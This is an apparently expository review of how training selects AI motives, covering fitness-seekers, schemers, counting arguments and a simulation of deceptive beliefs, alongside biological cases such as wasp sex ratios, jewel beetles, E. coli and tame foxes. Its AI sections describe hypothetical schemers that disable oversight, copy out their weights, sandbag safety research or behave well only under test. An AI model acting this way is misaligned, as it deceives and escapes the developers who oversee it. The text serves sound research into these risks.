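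Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think fitness-seekers are somewhat likely to keep following whatever incentives they meet after training, which would make them easier to control than schemers. Both admit it's unclear how a reward-seeker would act, as with the robot whose reward button was removed.

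An "honest test" can distinguish some fitness-seekers from others. Developers credibly offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. An agent that wants influence in deployment declines, because accepting would reduce its chances of being deployed.

A schemer has a goal that it could better achieve with influence in deployment. The usual example is wanting as many paperclips as possible in the long run, but almost any long-term goal would have the same effect. We can therefore predict, without knowing its goal, that a schemer will seek power after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, gives disabling oversight systems and steering the alignment of future models as examples of this power-seeking.

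Schemers may fit training slightly less well than fitness-seekers, because they want influence only as a means to something else and may sometimes risk losing it. A schemer might try to copy its weights out of the company's control, or do deliberately poor work on safety research. It might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity and get caught. But rewarding an agent for good steps instead of good results wouldn't disadvantage schemers, since they can produce whatever steps earn the reward.

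A kludge is a bundle of narrower drives that together earn the highest reward. Each drive only has to correlate with reward in a few situations, so a kludge can include rules and habits that aren't aimed at any outcome. After training, many kludges would still produce much the same behaviour as before, but some would include drives that lead the agent to seize power when it can.

Whether training produces kludges of task-specific drives depends partly on how varied the training is. When an agent meets a new kind of task, it may have no drive suited to it but still know what would score well. Training then strengthens more general motives, such as wanting reward. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one drive for each could be enough.

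These distinctions matter for interpreting cheating. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that a more capable reward-seeker would have reason to find new ways to get reward, such as manipulating people. An agent that cheats because of a few narrow drives would probably stick to strategies similar to those it used in training.

The category of kludges is very broad. Mallen and Shlegeris note that we can describe any behaviour as a collection of drives, each of which is to do what the agent in fact does in a given situation. They see this as an advantage, because it fits habits and goals into one framework. But it also means that predicting "the agent will be some kind of kludge" rules out no behaviour. A useful forecast has to specify which drives training is likely to produce.

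### Why the intended motive can lose

In the table, the agent that does the task properly gets the lowest reward, because it fails the faulty test and doesn't flatter. Developers could fix the test and give accurate summaries full marks. They could also change the instructions so that following them earns the highest reward. Inoculation prompting, for example, does this by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training.

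If developers fixed both flaws, the properly motivated agent would get 15 points, but so would a competent reward-seeker or schemer, so a perfect reward only produces a tie. Mallen and Shlegeris expect flaws to become harder to avoid as developers train AIs on more difficult tasks.

The intended motive can keep most of its influence even when the reward is flawed. The agent might act on a small additional drive when tests are faulty and on the intended motive the rest of the time. Training may also stop long before the agent's behaviour is optimal.

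Training might also change what the agent believes rather than what it wants. After losing points for refusing to hard-code an answer, an agent that wants to help might come to believe that its developers like hard-coded answers. If the developers convinced it that they don't, it should stop hard-coding. A reward-seeker would have no reason to stop as long as it expected hard-coding to get more reward.

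### What reward leaves open

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "implicit prior" for everything else that makes some motives more likely than others. They compare their method to Bayesian updating, which multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds afterwards. For example, if the intended motive is 100 times as likely as reward-seeking before reinforcement learning, and the rewards favour reward-seeking by a factor of 20, the intended motive is still five times as likely afterwards. In such cases, a forecaster who simply picked the motive with the highest reward would be wrong most of the time.

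For fixed policies that follow the replicator equation, the comparison is exact. After time t, the shares of two policies satisfy:

w_i(t) ÷ w_j(t) = [w_i(0) ÷ w_j(0)] × e^((r_i − r_j)t)

The initial ratio corresponds to the prior odds, and the exponential to the likelihood ratio. The comparison fails under plain gradient ascent, which favours the more common of two equally rewarded policies.

The comparison with Bayesian updating also breaks down because reinforcement learning only rewards what the model actually does, while Bayesian updating tests every hypothesis against the evidence. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without ever trying some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded. In those cases, the models' behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining.

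In Bayesian updating, enough evidence usually overwhelms the prior. Similarly, the influence of pretraining should fade as developers do more reinforcement learning, but other biases may not. For example, a schemer might only ever pursue reward during training. The circuits that would make it act differently elsewhere would go unused and might weaken, which would turn the schemer into a reward-seeker. More training wouldn't counteract this, and might give those circuits more time to weaken.

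A bias towards simplicity could favour general motives, since one motive that works everywhere may take up fewer weights than dozens of narrow drives. It might also favour schemers, models that behave well in training in order to gain power later, because so many goals lead to scheming that some of them are bound to be simple. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) doubts that this advantage is large, because any capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values, whatever its goals. A simpler goal therefore reduces only the number of weights needed to connect one of these concepts to the model's motives.

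Carlsmith also complains that people often use the word "simplicity" vaguely. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, measures an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it down. That definition is clear, but it doesn't establish that gradient descent favours short code.

Training that favours speed probably puts schemers at a disadvantage, because they have to work out that scoring well now will help them later, and keep checking whether the time has come to act. Carlsmith guesses that this outweighs the advantage of having a simpler goal, and suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure.

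A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in sequence before producing each word. This limit applies whatever the reward is, so speed can be part of the prior. One reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's post objected that it isn't, because slowness can only hurt a motive by lowering its reward. That is true where the penalty comes from developers deducting points for long answers.

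The order of events in training can matter too. If an agent gets caught using a trick early on and loses points, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned more. Mallen and Shlegeris find this sort of path dependence somewhat plausible. They concede that their method won't help much if it is common, because the graph shows a single training episode and leaves out the agent's history.

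### The counting argument for scheming

According to the counting argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer unless we have some reason to think otherwise, because there are "more" schemers that get a high reward than there are models of other kinds. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model with the intended goal has to want gold coins, and a reward-seeker has to want reward. But a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, and any of these goals could lead it to collect coins now to gain power later.

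Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any particular model that gets a high reward, when training may favour one kind over another. A city might have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but someone who prefers Mexican food will probably still choose a Mexican restaurant.

Even if schemer goals vastly outnumber other goals, that advantage may not be hard to overcome. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for each non-schemer goal, and each gradient step can rule out half of the goals that remain. Then 100 steps are enough to cancel the advantage, and training a very large model may take more than a million. Carlsmith made up the ratio, so the example only shows that training needn't produce a schemer just because schemer goals are far more numerous.

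He gives more weight to a looser argument, which he calls hazy. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good explanation of why training would avoid them all. His overall estimate, based on this and other arguments, was about a 25% chance that a model would become a schemer after standard training on long and varied real-world tasks. The estimate assumes that the model is somewhat better than humans, understands its own situation and pursues goals coherently.

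In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their main objection to counting arguments is that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn anything general. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the training data perfectly. A function picked at random from these would get only about one in 20,000 of the other sums right, but the network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

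Bad solutions are also reachable. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though the bad networks were often nearby in the space of possible weights.

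Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to choose between. Under this rule, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The question has no definite answer until we specify how to choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we pick its two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random.

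Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong thing. Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function, and simple functions have more such settings. Imagine a network with 1,000 bits of weights, in which memorising the training answers takes up 800 bits and a rule for addition takes up 300. The other bits can have any value, so 2^200 settings memorise the answers and 2^700 settings add. Counting settings therefore predicts that the network will learn to add.

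This answers the overfitting objection to the counting argument, but it turns that argument into one about simplicity. Another reply to the essay argues that simplicity still favours scheming, because a program containing "the goal is" followed by whatever bits happen to come next is shorter than one containing "the goal is helpfulness". It concedes that considerations of speed count against scheming.

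That argument assumes that a network has something like a slot for a goal, separate from the skills it uses to pursue that goal. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely, because keeping the two separate is inefficient. They see talk of goals as a way of summarising patterns of behaviour. For instance, a hospital system might generate many plans for an operation and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched through enough plans, it would probably find one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever instead of operating. It would be unlikely to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, even though that would also prevent lawsuits.

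The overfitting example is a good reason not to predict the results of training by counting functions. It is weaker evidence that training avoids schemers. A schemer would also answer new addition problems correctly, and it would pursue the same goal before and after deployment. To extend the example to schemers, we would need to know which property training favours in networks and whether schemers lack it.

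Belrose and Pope suggest one such property. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with something. This may make scheming less likely, but it can't rule it out, because Barzdukas and colleagues' small model answered or refused the same question depending on a single label, although they had trained it to do so.

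The main disagreement is about how much we can learn from systems that can't scheme. One critic of counting arguments pointed out that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels made agents pursue it much more reliably, although countless strange policies would also have fitted those levels. The reply was that a CoinRun agent doesn't understand its training. For a model that does, nearly every long-term goal fits every training example, because the best way to achieve the goal is to give the right answers for now. More varied examples therefore couldn't rule out scheming the way they could rule out a strategy like "go right" in CoinRun. They might still help if they taught the model a better goal before it became capable of scheming.

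*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a middle position, that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how developers actually train AI. In the comments, its author gives an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, probably only a tiny fraction would give it legs. But real animals that intelligent often have legs, because natural selection doesn't pick sequences at random.

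### Developers' tests as a second round of selection

Companies test models before deploying them, and retrain or discard those that behave badly. A motive therefore lasts only if models that have it pass these tests as well as do well in training. A well-designed test should catch a reward-seeker. Schemers and agents that want to be deployed are harder to catch, because they have a reason to pass.

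For example, imagine 100 training runs, of which 60 produce the intended motive, 30 produce reward-seekers and 10 produce schemers. A test rejects 3 of the 60 good models, 27 of the reward-seekers and 1 of the schemers. Of the 69 that pass, 57 are good, 3 are reward-seekers and 9 are schemers. The proportion of bad models has fallen from 40% to 17%, so the test was worth doing. But the proportion of schemers has risen from 10% to 13%, and they now make up three quarters of the bad models.

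*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* applies this reasoning to different kinds of reward-seeker. It argues that reinforcement learning favours agents that care only about reward in the current episode (roughly one training task), and that these are the most likely kind. Agents that also want later reward might try to protect that goal from being trained away. The post argues that these agents are moderately likely, because developers' tests would select for them.

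Retraining a model until it passes a set of tests can also make those tests unreliable, because the model may learn to recognise them or to behave well only when tested. Mallen and Shlegeris believe this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A simulation of selection by imperfect tests

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates what happens when tests decide which models developers build on. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs" rather than a language model. Each belief has one number for how much it helps on an alignment test and another for its true value to the world. Models with better test scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation, while true value has no direct effect on copying.

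Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it helps on the test but has negative value. If ρ is the correlation between the two numbers, the proportion of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

This is 25% when the correlation is zero, about 10% when it is 0.8, and zero when it is perfect.

With no correlation, the proportion of deceptive beliefs rose from 25% to an average of 34.7% over 50 runs. Selection removed beliefs that did badly on the test, but it couldn't separate good beliefs from bad ones among those that did well. With a perfect correlation, no deceptive beliefs remained. Final test scores were almost the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the scores couldn't have known whether the test was worthless or perfect.

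Copying alone can't create new combinations of beliefs. When Eicher added mutations, which occasionally swapped one belief for another, strong selection raised the average test score from about 0.70 to 0.96. The models' true value fell slightly as selection became stronger.

Eicher then tried several remedies. Gradually improving the correlation between the test and true value reduced the proportion of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs slightly lowered true value. Combining both with mutation reduced the proportion of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raised true value. Eicher concludes that test scores improved as well, but the paper's statistics show no significant change. Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so we can't tell whether all three were necessary.

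Another of the paper's results is less striking than it looks, because its two figures measure different things. In a version with three clusters of beliefs, deceptive beliefs seem to rise from 10% to 32%. The 10% is the size of the cluster labelled deceptive, while the 32% counts every belief that helps on the test and has negative value, including any from the other clusters.

The simulated models don't plan and don't know they are being tested, so they can't scheme. The results are more relevant to kludges, in which a harmful drive can survive because the tests happen to reward it.

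### What the method leaves out

Mallen and Shlegeris describe their model as a simplification. It is most reliable for AIs that understand the consequences of their actions. Schemers depend on this understanding more than most, because they have to recognise whether they are in training, in a test or in real use. The model may stop being useful if advanced AIs do most of the work of building their successors and can shape the successors' motives in fine detail.

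*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says the model's most important omission is reflection. An AI that thinks about what it wants might change its mind, and this could be the main cause of its motives. The post also stresses culture, because much of what people want comes from the societies they live in rather than from selection on their ancestors' behaviour. AIs that share memories or talk to one another could similarly pick up motives after training. The agents in Vaid's teams already learn to cheat from one another without any change to their weights.

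A forecaster can account for learning after deployment by choosing a date and asking what would give a motive influence by then. Reflection is harder to account for, because a motive that an AI adopts after thinking it over may never have earned any reward.

The method makes predictions that developers can test. One reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's post proposed rewarding models for arbitrary or harmful behaviour and measuring how quickly they take it up. Any model would probably do so after enough training, but a reward-seeker that knew what the grader wanted should switch almost immediately. A model with narrower drives would first have to come across the rewarded behaviour by chance. A slow response would be harder to interpret, because a schemer might also hold back to look safe.

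## How well selection predicts the behaviour of animals and microbes

Biologists have long tried to predict what animals do from what natural selection favours, and some of their best results concern sex ratios. Ronald Fisher's argument for equal numbers of sons and daughters assumed random mating. In 1967, William Hamilton worked out what selection favours when a few females lay eggs in one patch, the offspring mate there, and only the daughters leave. Under these conditions, which he called local mate competition, a mother's sons compete partly with one another for mates, so each extra son is worth less to her.

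### Hamilton's sex ratio

Suppose n females each lay the same number of eggs in a patch. If one of them makes a fraction x of her eggs male and the others make a fraction y male, her success is proportional to:

(1 − x) + x × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)] ÷ [x + (n − 1)y]

The first part counts her daughters. The second counts the females that her sons mate with, which is the number of females in the patch multiplied by her sons' share of the males. We want the fraction that no female can improve on when all the others use it. Setting the slope with respect to x to zero, and then setting y equal to x, gives:

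x = (n − 1) ÷ 2n

The predicted proportion of males is 1/4 for two females and 2/5 for five, and it approaches Fisher's one half as n grows.

For example, suppose two females lay 100 eggs each, half of them male. Each female has 50 daughters, and her sons mate with 50 females, for a total of 100. If one female switched to 25 sons, she would have 75 daughters. Her sons would be a third of the males and would mate with about 42 of the 125 females, so her total would rise to about 117. Once both females produce 25 sons, each has a total of 150, and either would lower her total by changing. With 35 sons her total would be about 147, and with 15 it would be 145.

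For a single female, the formula gives no sons at all, so the real prediction is just enough sons to mate with her daughters.

Many tests of the theory use wasps, because a mother wasp can control the sex of each egg by fertilising it to produce a daughter or leaving it unfertilised to produce a son. Inbreeding makes these mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons, which slightly lowers the predicted share of males, to 21% for two females and 38% for five.

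*Nasonia vitripennis* is a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. In *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation* (2018), Cook, Boulton and colleagues let 405 females lay eggs either alone or with four or nine others. The proportion of sons rose with the number of females laying together, as Hamilton's theory predicts.

Shuker, Pen and colleagues (2005), in *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition*, derived new predictions for a second female who reaches a patch after the first has left. In their experiments, about 14% of the first female's offspring were male. When the second female lays on a fresh pupa, one the first female has not used, her offspring there emerge later, after many of the first female's daughters have mated and gone. Her sons from that pupa were only 19% as successful at mating with the first female's daughters as the daughters'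 own brothers were. The model therefore predicts that she will produce more sons on a fresh pupa if another pupa in the patch already contains eggs, and more sons on the used pupa if she also lays on a fresh one. Both changes went in the predicted direction.

Fig wasps provide a broader test, because their offspring mate inside the fig where they hatch. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical figures of 10% males with one mother, 25% with two and 40% with four. The formula, corrected for inbreeding, gives 21% for two and 35% for four. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, compared predictions with data from 25 species. Only two of 33 data sets had a lower proportion of males when a second mother was present, so the predicted direction was nearly always right. But the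 proportion of males in the average brood was lower than predicted, by 1.5 percentage points with two mothers and 4.3 with three. Greeff and Kjellberg think biologists have exaggerated how closely the theory fits.

Hamilton's original model fails badly for some other wasps. In several species of *Melittobia*, a lone female produces about 2% males, and the proportion hardly changes when many females lay eggs together, though the model predicts that it should rise. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* suggests that the females cooperate, which the model leaves out.

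### The rule a wasp follows

A fig wasp can produce roughly the right sex ratio without counting her rivals. Greeff and Kjellberg describe experiments in which researchers killed mothers partway through laying. The mothers had laid mostly sons and would have laid mostly daughters afterwards. A wasp that would lay 18 sons and then 162 daughters would have 10% male offspring. If a rival took up half the space and she had to stop after 90 eggs, 20% would be male, which is close to the best ratio for two mothers.

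If a fig is so crowded that she has to stop after 30 eggs, her brood will be 60% male, although Hamilton's formula never goes above 50%. Broods do become mostly male when there are unnaturally many mothers in a fig. Someone could have predicted this error from the laying order, but from what selection favours alone they would have predicted just under half males. The laying order isn't the whole explanation, because mothers of some species also produce more sons when they share a fig. *Ceratosolen galili* mistakenly does this even when the other wasp belongs to a different species.

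*Nasonia* also responds to a limited set of cues. Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues used genetic markers to work out which wild females had laid which eggs (*Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*). The sex ratio of a female's offspring on a pupa depended on her share of the eggs there. It didn't depend directly on how many females were using the patch, or on whether she was related to them or to her mate, although extended versions of the theory suggest these should matter. *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation* (2004) concludes that biologists need to know the mechanism behind a behaviour to fully understand how it benefits the animal.

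### Beetles and beer bottles

Male jewel beetles in Western Australia fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the flightless females, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. In 1981, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found some of these males trying to mate with beer bottles. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), they suggested that the males were attracted by the colour of the glass and the light reflecting off its bumps. WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) describes the females as big, golden brown and dimpled, much like the bottles of the time. When Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, six males mounted them and stayed until removed.

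In an evolutionary trap, a response that once helped an animal survive or reproduce now harms it because the environment has changed. When the harmful response is a choice of where to live or breed, biologists call it an ecological trap. For example, some aquatic insects lay their eggs on roads and buildings that reflect polarised light more strongly than streams do, and the eggs die. *Ecological and evolutionary factors of intraspecific variation in inducible defenses* takes the term "ecological trap" from a 2002 paper by Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman.

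Fitness alone wrongly predicts that the male beetle will ignore bottles, since he gains nothing by courting them. To predict the mistake, we need to know what he responds to. *Rapid environmental change in games* describes the hypothesis that animals' responses to rapid change depend on the links between cues and behaviour that evolved in their ancestral surroundings. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* describes the related cue similarity hypothesis, which says that an unfamiliar cue is more likely to produce the usual response if it resembles a familiar one.

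This hypothesis predicts an animal's response, but not whether the response will harm the animal. Some prey flee from an unfamiliar predator because it resembles a native one, and they benefit. Turtles and seabirds can die from swallowing plastic that looks like food. Some animals learn to avoid a trap, but *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that with other traps an animal gets only one chance in its life.

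Gwynne and Rentz identified the beetle's likely cues after seeing the mistake, which is easier than predicting it, because almost anything a beetle courted would resemble a female in some way. There is a little independent evidence for these cues. Weir (2008), in *Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1879*, mentions a male photographed on a piece of orange peel, which has a similar colour and texture. WGBH reports that the beetles lost interest once brewers switched to smooth glass. A stronger test would be to predict which objects the males would mount, then vary colour, size and bumps separately.

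Such forecasts are possible in principle. Farmers once used red insulators on electric fences, and hummingbirds died when they touched the wire with their beaks. Anyone who knew that hummingbirds feed at red flowers had reason to worry about those insulators. But *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* observes that researchers have spent more effort documenting ecological traps than studying the senses and decisions behind them. In many cases, nobody may know which cue is responsible until after the trap has harmed animals.

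### Replaying evolution in bacteria

Selection can also favour a trait that hardly ever arises. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone, and they have grown in a medium with limited glucose ever since. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes the first 65,000 generations. All twelve populations evolved faster growth and larger cells. Mutations often affected the same genes in different populations, though rarely at the same point in the DNA.

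A forecaster could therefore have predicted that the bacteria would get better at growing on glucose, but might have been wrong about when they would stop improving. Their fitness was still rising after 61,500 generations, whereas *Microbial Experimental Evolution* suggests that a biologist twenty years earlier might have expected it to peak after a few thousand.

The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so, and its numbers grew several-fold. None of the other eleven has evolved it, although it would help them too. The absence of this ability in all twelve populations after 30,000 generations didn't show that it would never evolve. Even if each population had a 22% chance of evolving it in that time, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them would.

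Citrate use might have evolved in only one population because it needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could happen at any time in any population. Or it might have needed earlier mutations that happened to accumulate in just that one. Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples every 500 generations, which Blount and other researchers used to replay the successful population's evolution thousands of times from 16 points in its history. Citrate use evolved again only in populations started from generation 20,000 or later, which favours the second explanation.

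Later work found that the effect of citrate use on fitness had changed as the bacteria evolved. Citrate use would have been slightly beneficial to the original bacteria, but any rare mutant with it would have lost out to others that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements then made citrate use harmful. Further mutations between generations 10,000 and 29,000 made it slightly beneficial again. By then, there was less competition from new glucose mutations, so citrate users could survive long enough to improve. The medium stayed the same throughout, so nobody could have predicted these changes from the environment alone.

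Researchers still dispute how much the result depended on chance. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question the emphasis on contingency, or dependence on accidents in a population's history. Blount and colleagues acknowledge that another study obtained more citrate users, but only through prolonged and intense selection for citrate use. A trait that rarely evolves under one form of selection may therefore evolve much more easily under another.

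Their review also surveys 51 evolution experiments on 17 species. Populations that start out the same and evolve in the same conditions usually end up with similar fitness. The traits and mutations behind that fitness vary more, and populations that are equally fit in the conditions they evolved in often differ in fitness in other conditions.

Researchers took a clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and used it to start three new populations on maltose, another sugar. The clones varied greatly in how well they initially grew on maltose, so their shared history on glucose was a poor guide to how they would do immediately after the change. After 1,000 generations of selection on maltose, most of these differences in fitness had gone.

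Blount and colleagues find that close relatives tend to evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones. For example, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, are distant relatives that both dig grubs out of wood. The woodpecker uses its beak and long tongue, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. Blount and colleagues can't say how often evolution repeats itself in nature, because biologists rarely know how many species faced the same challenge without evolving the same solution.

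### Breeding foxes for tameness

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Russia. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. About 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation bred. Most of the original foxes had been fearful or aggressive towards people. Within several generations, the selected foxes sought human contact.

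Other traits changed too. *The domestication of the larynx* reports white spots, floppy ears, curly tails and tail-wagging within six generations, and describes all four as unselected. But the skull study lists tail-wagging among the signs of friendliness experimenters used to choose which foxes to breed, so tail-wagging probably shouldn't count as a by-product. *Human Social Evolution* also lists shorter snouts and legs, more frequent mating and a less active stress-hormone system. Many domesticated animals share some of these traits, which biologists call the domestication syndrome.

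In 2019, Lord and colleagues challenged this account. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* summarises their objections. The founding foxes came from farms rather than the wild, and already had some of the traits that other researchers attributed to selection for tameness. Lord and colleagues also argued that the experiment began with a small number of unusually friendly foxes, so traits these foxes happened to have could have become common by chance. Their review found no species that met all their criteria for the syndrome.

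Zeder replied that finding signs of the syndrome in the founders can't show that the syndrome doesn't exist. That is correct, but it doesn't show that breeding for tameness produced the traits in this experiment. The breeders did bring in foxes from other Siberian farms to limit inbreeding and the effects of chance, but this is only a partial answer because those foxes may have carried the same traits. *Fear and Foxes* traces the Russian stock partly to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders already had foxes that would reproduce in captivity.

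A similar experiment on wild-caught rats is better evidence that selection for tameness has side effects, because the selection also changed the rats' physiology and brain chemistry. Some side effects are easier to predict than others. If the stress-hormone system helps cause fear, we would expect breeding less fearful foxes to change it. But a breeder could predict floppy ears only by knowing that the foxes tended to inherit them together with tameness.

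### When predictions from selection work

Selection predicts behaviour more reliably in situations that a species has often met. Greeff and Kjellberg note that if a fig usually has only one mother wasp, selection has had little opportunity to shape what a wasp does when there are two. Unnatural conditions can also disrupt behaviour that normally works well. Female *Nasonia* mate only once in the wild, but males in laboratory cultures harass them while they lay eggs. *A sex allocation cost to polyandry in a parasitoid wasp* (Boulton and Shuker, 2015) found that harassed females produced more sons even when selection would favour mostly daughters.

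The strength of selection determines how precise a forecast can be. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that a fig wasp that had a fig to herself and produced only 10% sons would gain 80% in fitness if every other wasp produced equal numbers of sons and daughters. Getting the number exactly right matters far less. In one example with two mothers, the best choice is 45 sons out of 210 eggs, but any number from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness. Such small differences could matter in a large population if conditions never changed, but the best number shifts with what the other mother does. Predicting that most of the brood will be female is therefore much safer than predicting the exact ratio.

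A forecaster also has to know what the animal can do. Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022), in *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*, found that *Nasonia* females short of sperm produced mostly sons, since they couldn't fertilise enough eggs. Selection may also fail to change a behaviour. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, selected spider mites for their choice of host plant for ten generations. The mites went on choosing cucumber over tomato, even though this had become the worse choice, possibly because they had too little heritable variation in preference for selection to act on. For *Nasonia*, by contrast, Pannebakker, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis*, attribute about 11% of the variation in sex ratio among their wasps to genetic differences.

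A forecaster can sometimes predict an animal's behaviour without knowing which cues it responds to, as long as conditions stay the same. Before there were beer bottles, a forecaster could predict that male jewel beetles would court females without knowing how the males recognised them. Once there were bottles, predicting what the males would court required knowing that they looked for something large, brown and bumpy.

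## The argument from human evolution to the goals of AI

Humans also behave differently now that their surroundings have changed. They made most of the changes themselves, and many people know what natural selection favours but choose other things. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers should expect something similar from the systems they train.

### The premises and the two conclusions

Yudkowsky made the argument briefly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded and Soares leads. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), called it his "central analogy", and chapter 4 of their 2025 book presents it to a general audience. It has three premises and a conclusion:

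1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans don't pursue inclusive genetic fitness, and when technology offered them other ways to satisfy their desires, they took them.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that produced this result.
4. So an AI trained by gradient descent will have goals that differ from what its training rewarded, in ways that are hard to foresee.

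In Soares's version, apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of fitness, because they couldn't reason about it. Humans can reason about fitness, but they invented condoms and would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food. Soares adds that clever people often want more accurate beliefs, but don't want to replace their pleasures with calculations about reproduction.

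Yudkowsky stresses that the change came late. By his account, humans were still aligned with fitness when farming began, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human abilities. Then a burst of technology, including contraception, broke many of the links between desire and reproduction almost at once.

The book's main example is the taste for sugar, which people can now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives an equivalent for AI. Developers who want a helpful system may reward it when people express approval. With more power than it had in training, the system might discover that drugging people makes them express more approval. The summary also mentions the peacock's tail, which illustrates how hard it is to predict what selection will produce. Unlike the taste for sugar, the tail still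 meets the selection criterion, because it helps a peacock win mates.

The argument can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that an AI's goals will differ somewhat from what its training rewarded, enough to change its behaviour in some new situations. The strong conclusion is that the difference will be catastrophic and nobody will be able to predict its form. The book depends on something close to the strong conclusion because its central claim, according to *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding.

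Soares makes a similar distinction in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He hopes it is uncontroversial that humans regularly trade fitness against other things they value. He accepts that there is more room to dispute the further claim that the future wouldn't be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only the way humans value fitness.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have a theoretical reason for expecting the human pattern to recur. Experience corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions. Yudkowsky argues that nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases but not the wider world. Soares adds that many kinds of training teach the same ways to think well, but leave open what to use the thinking for. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. He calls the moment when this happens the "sharp left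 turn".

One reader of Soares's post doubted that an AI would learn to think well at the same time as it began to determinedly pursue goals such as avoiding shutdown. The reader pointed out that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, yet people learned to harness enormous amounts of energy without learning to make matter in bulk. By the same reasoning, an AI might become a superhuman scientist long before it pursued any goal coherently enough to resist its developers.

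### Whether fitness was ever a target

Kaj Sotala objects to the first premise. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait in particular conditions, and that "optimised for fitness" is a misleading shorthand for this. Selection can favour bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote in some conditions, and bacteria that produce neither in others. Sotala contrasts this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The tactics that worked changed as AlphaGo's opponents improved, but training always rewarded it for winning.

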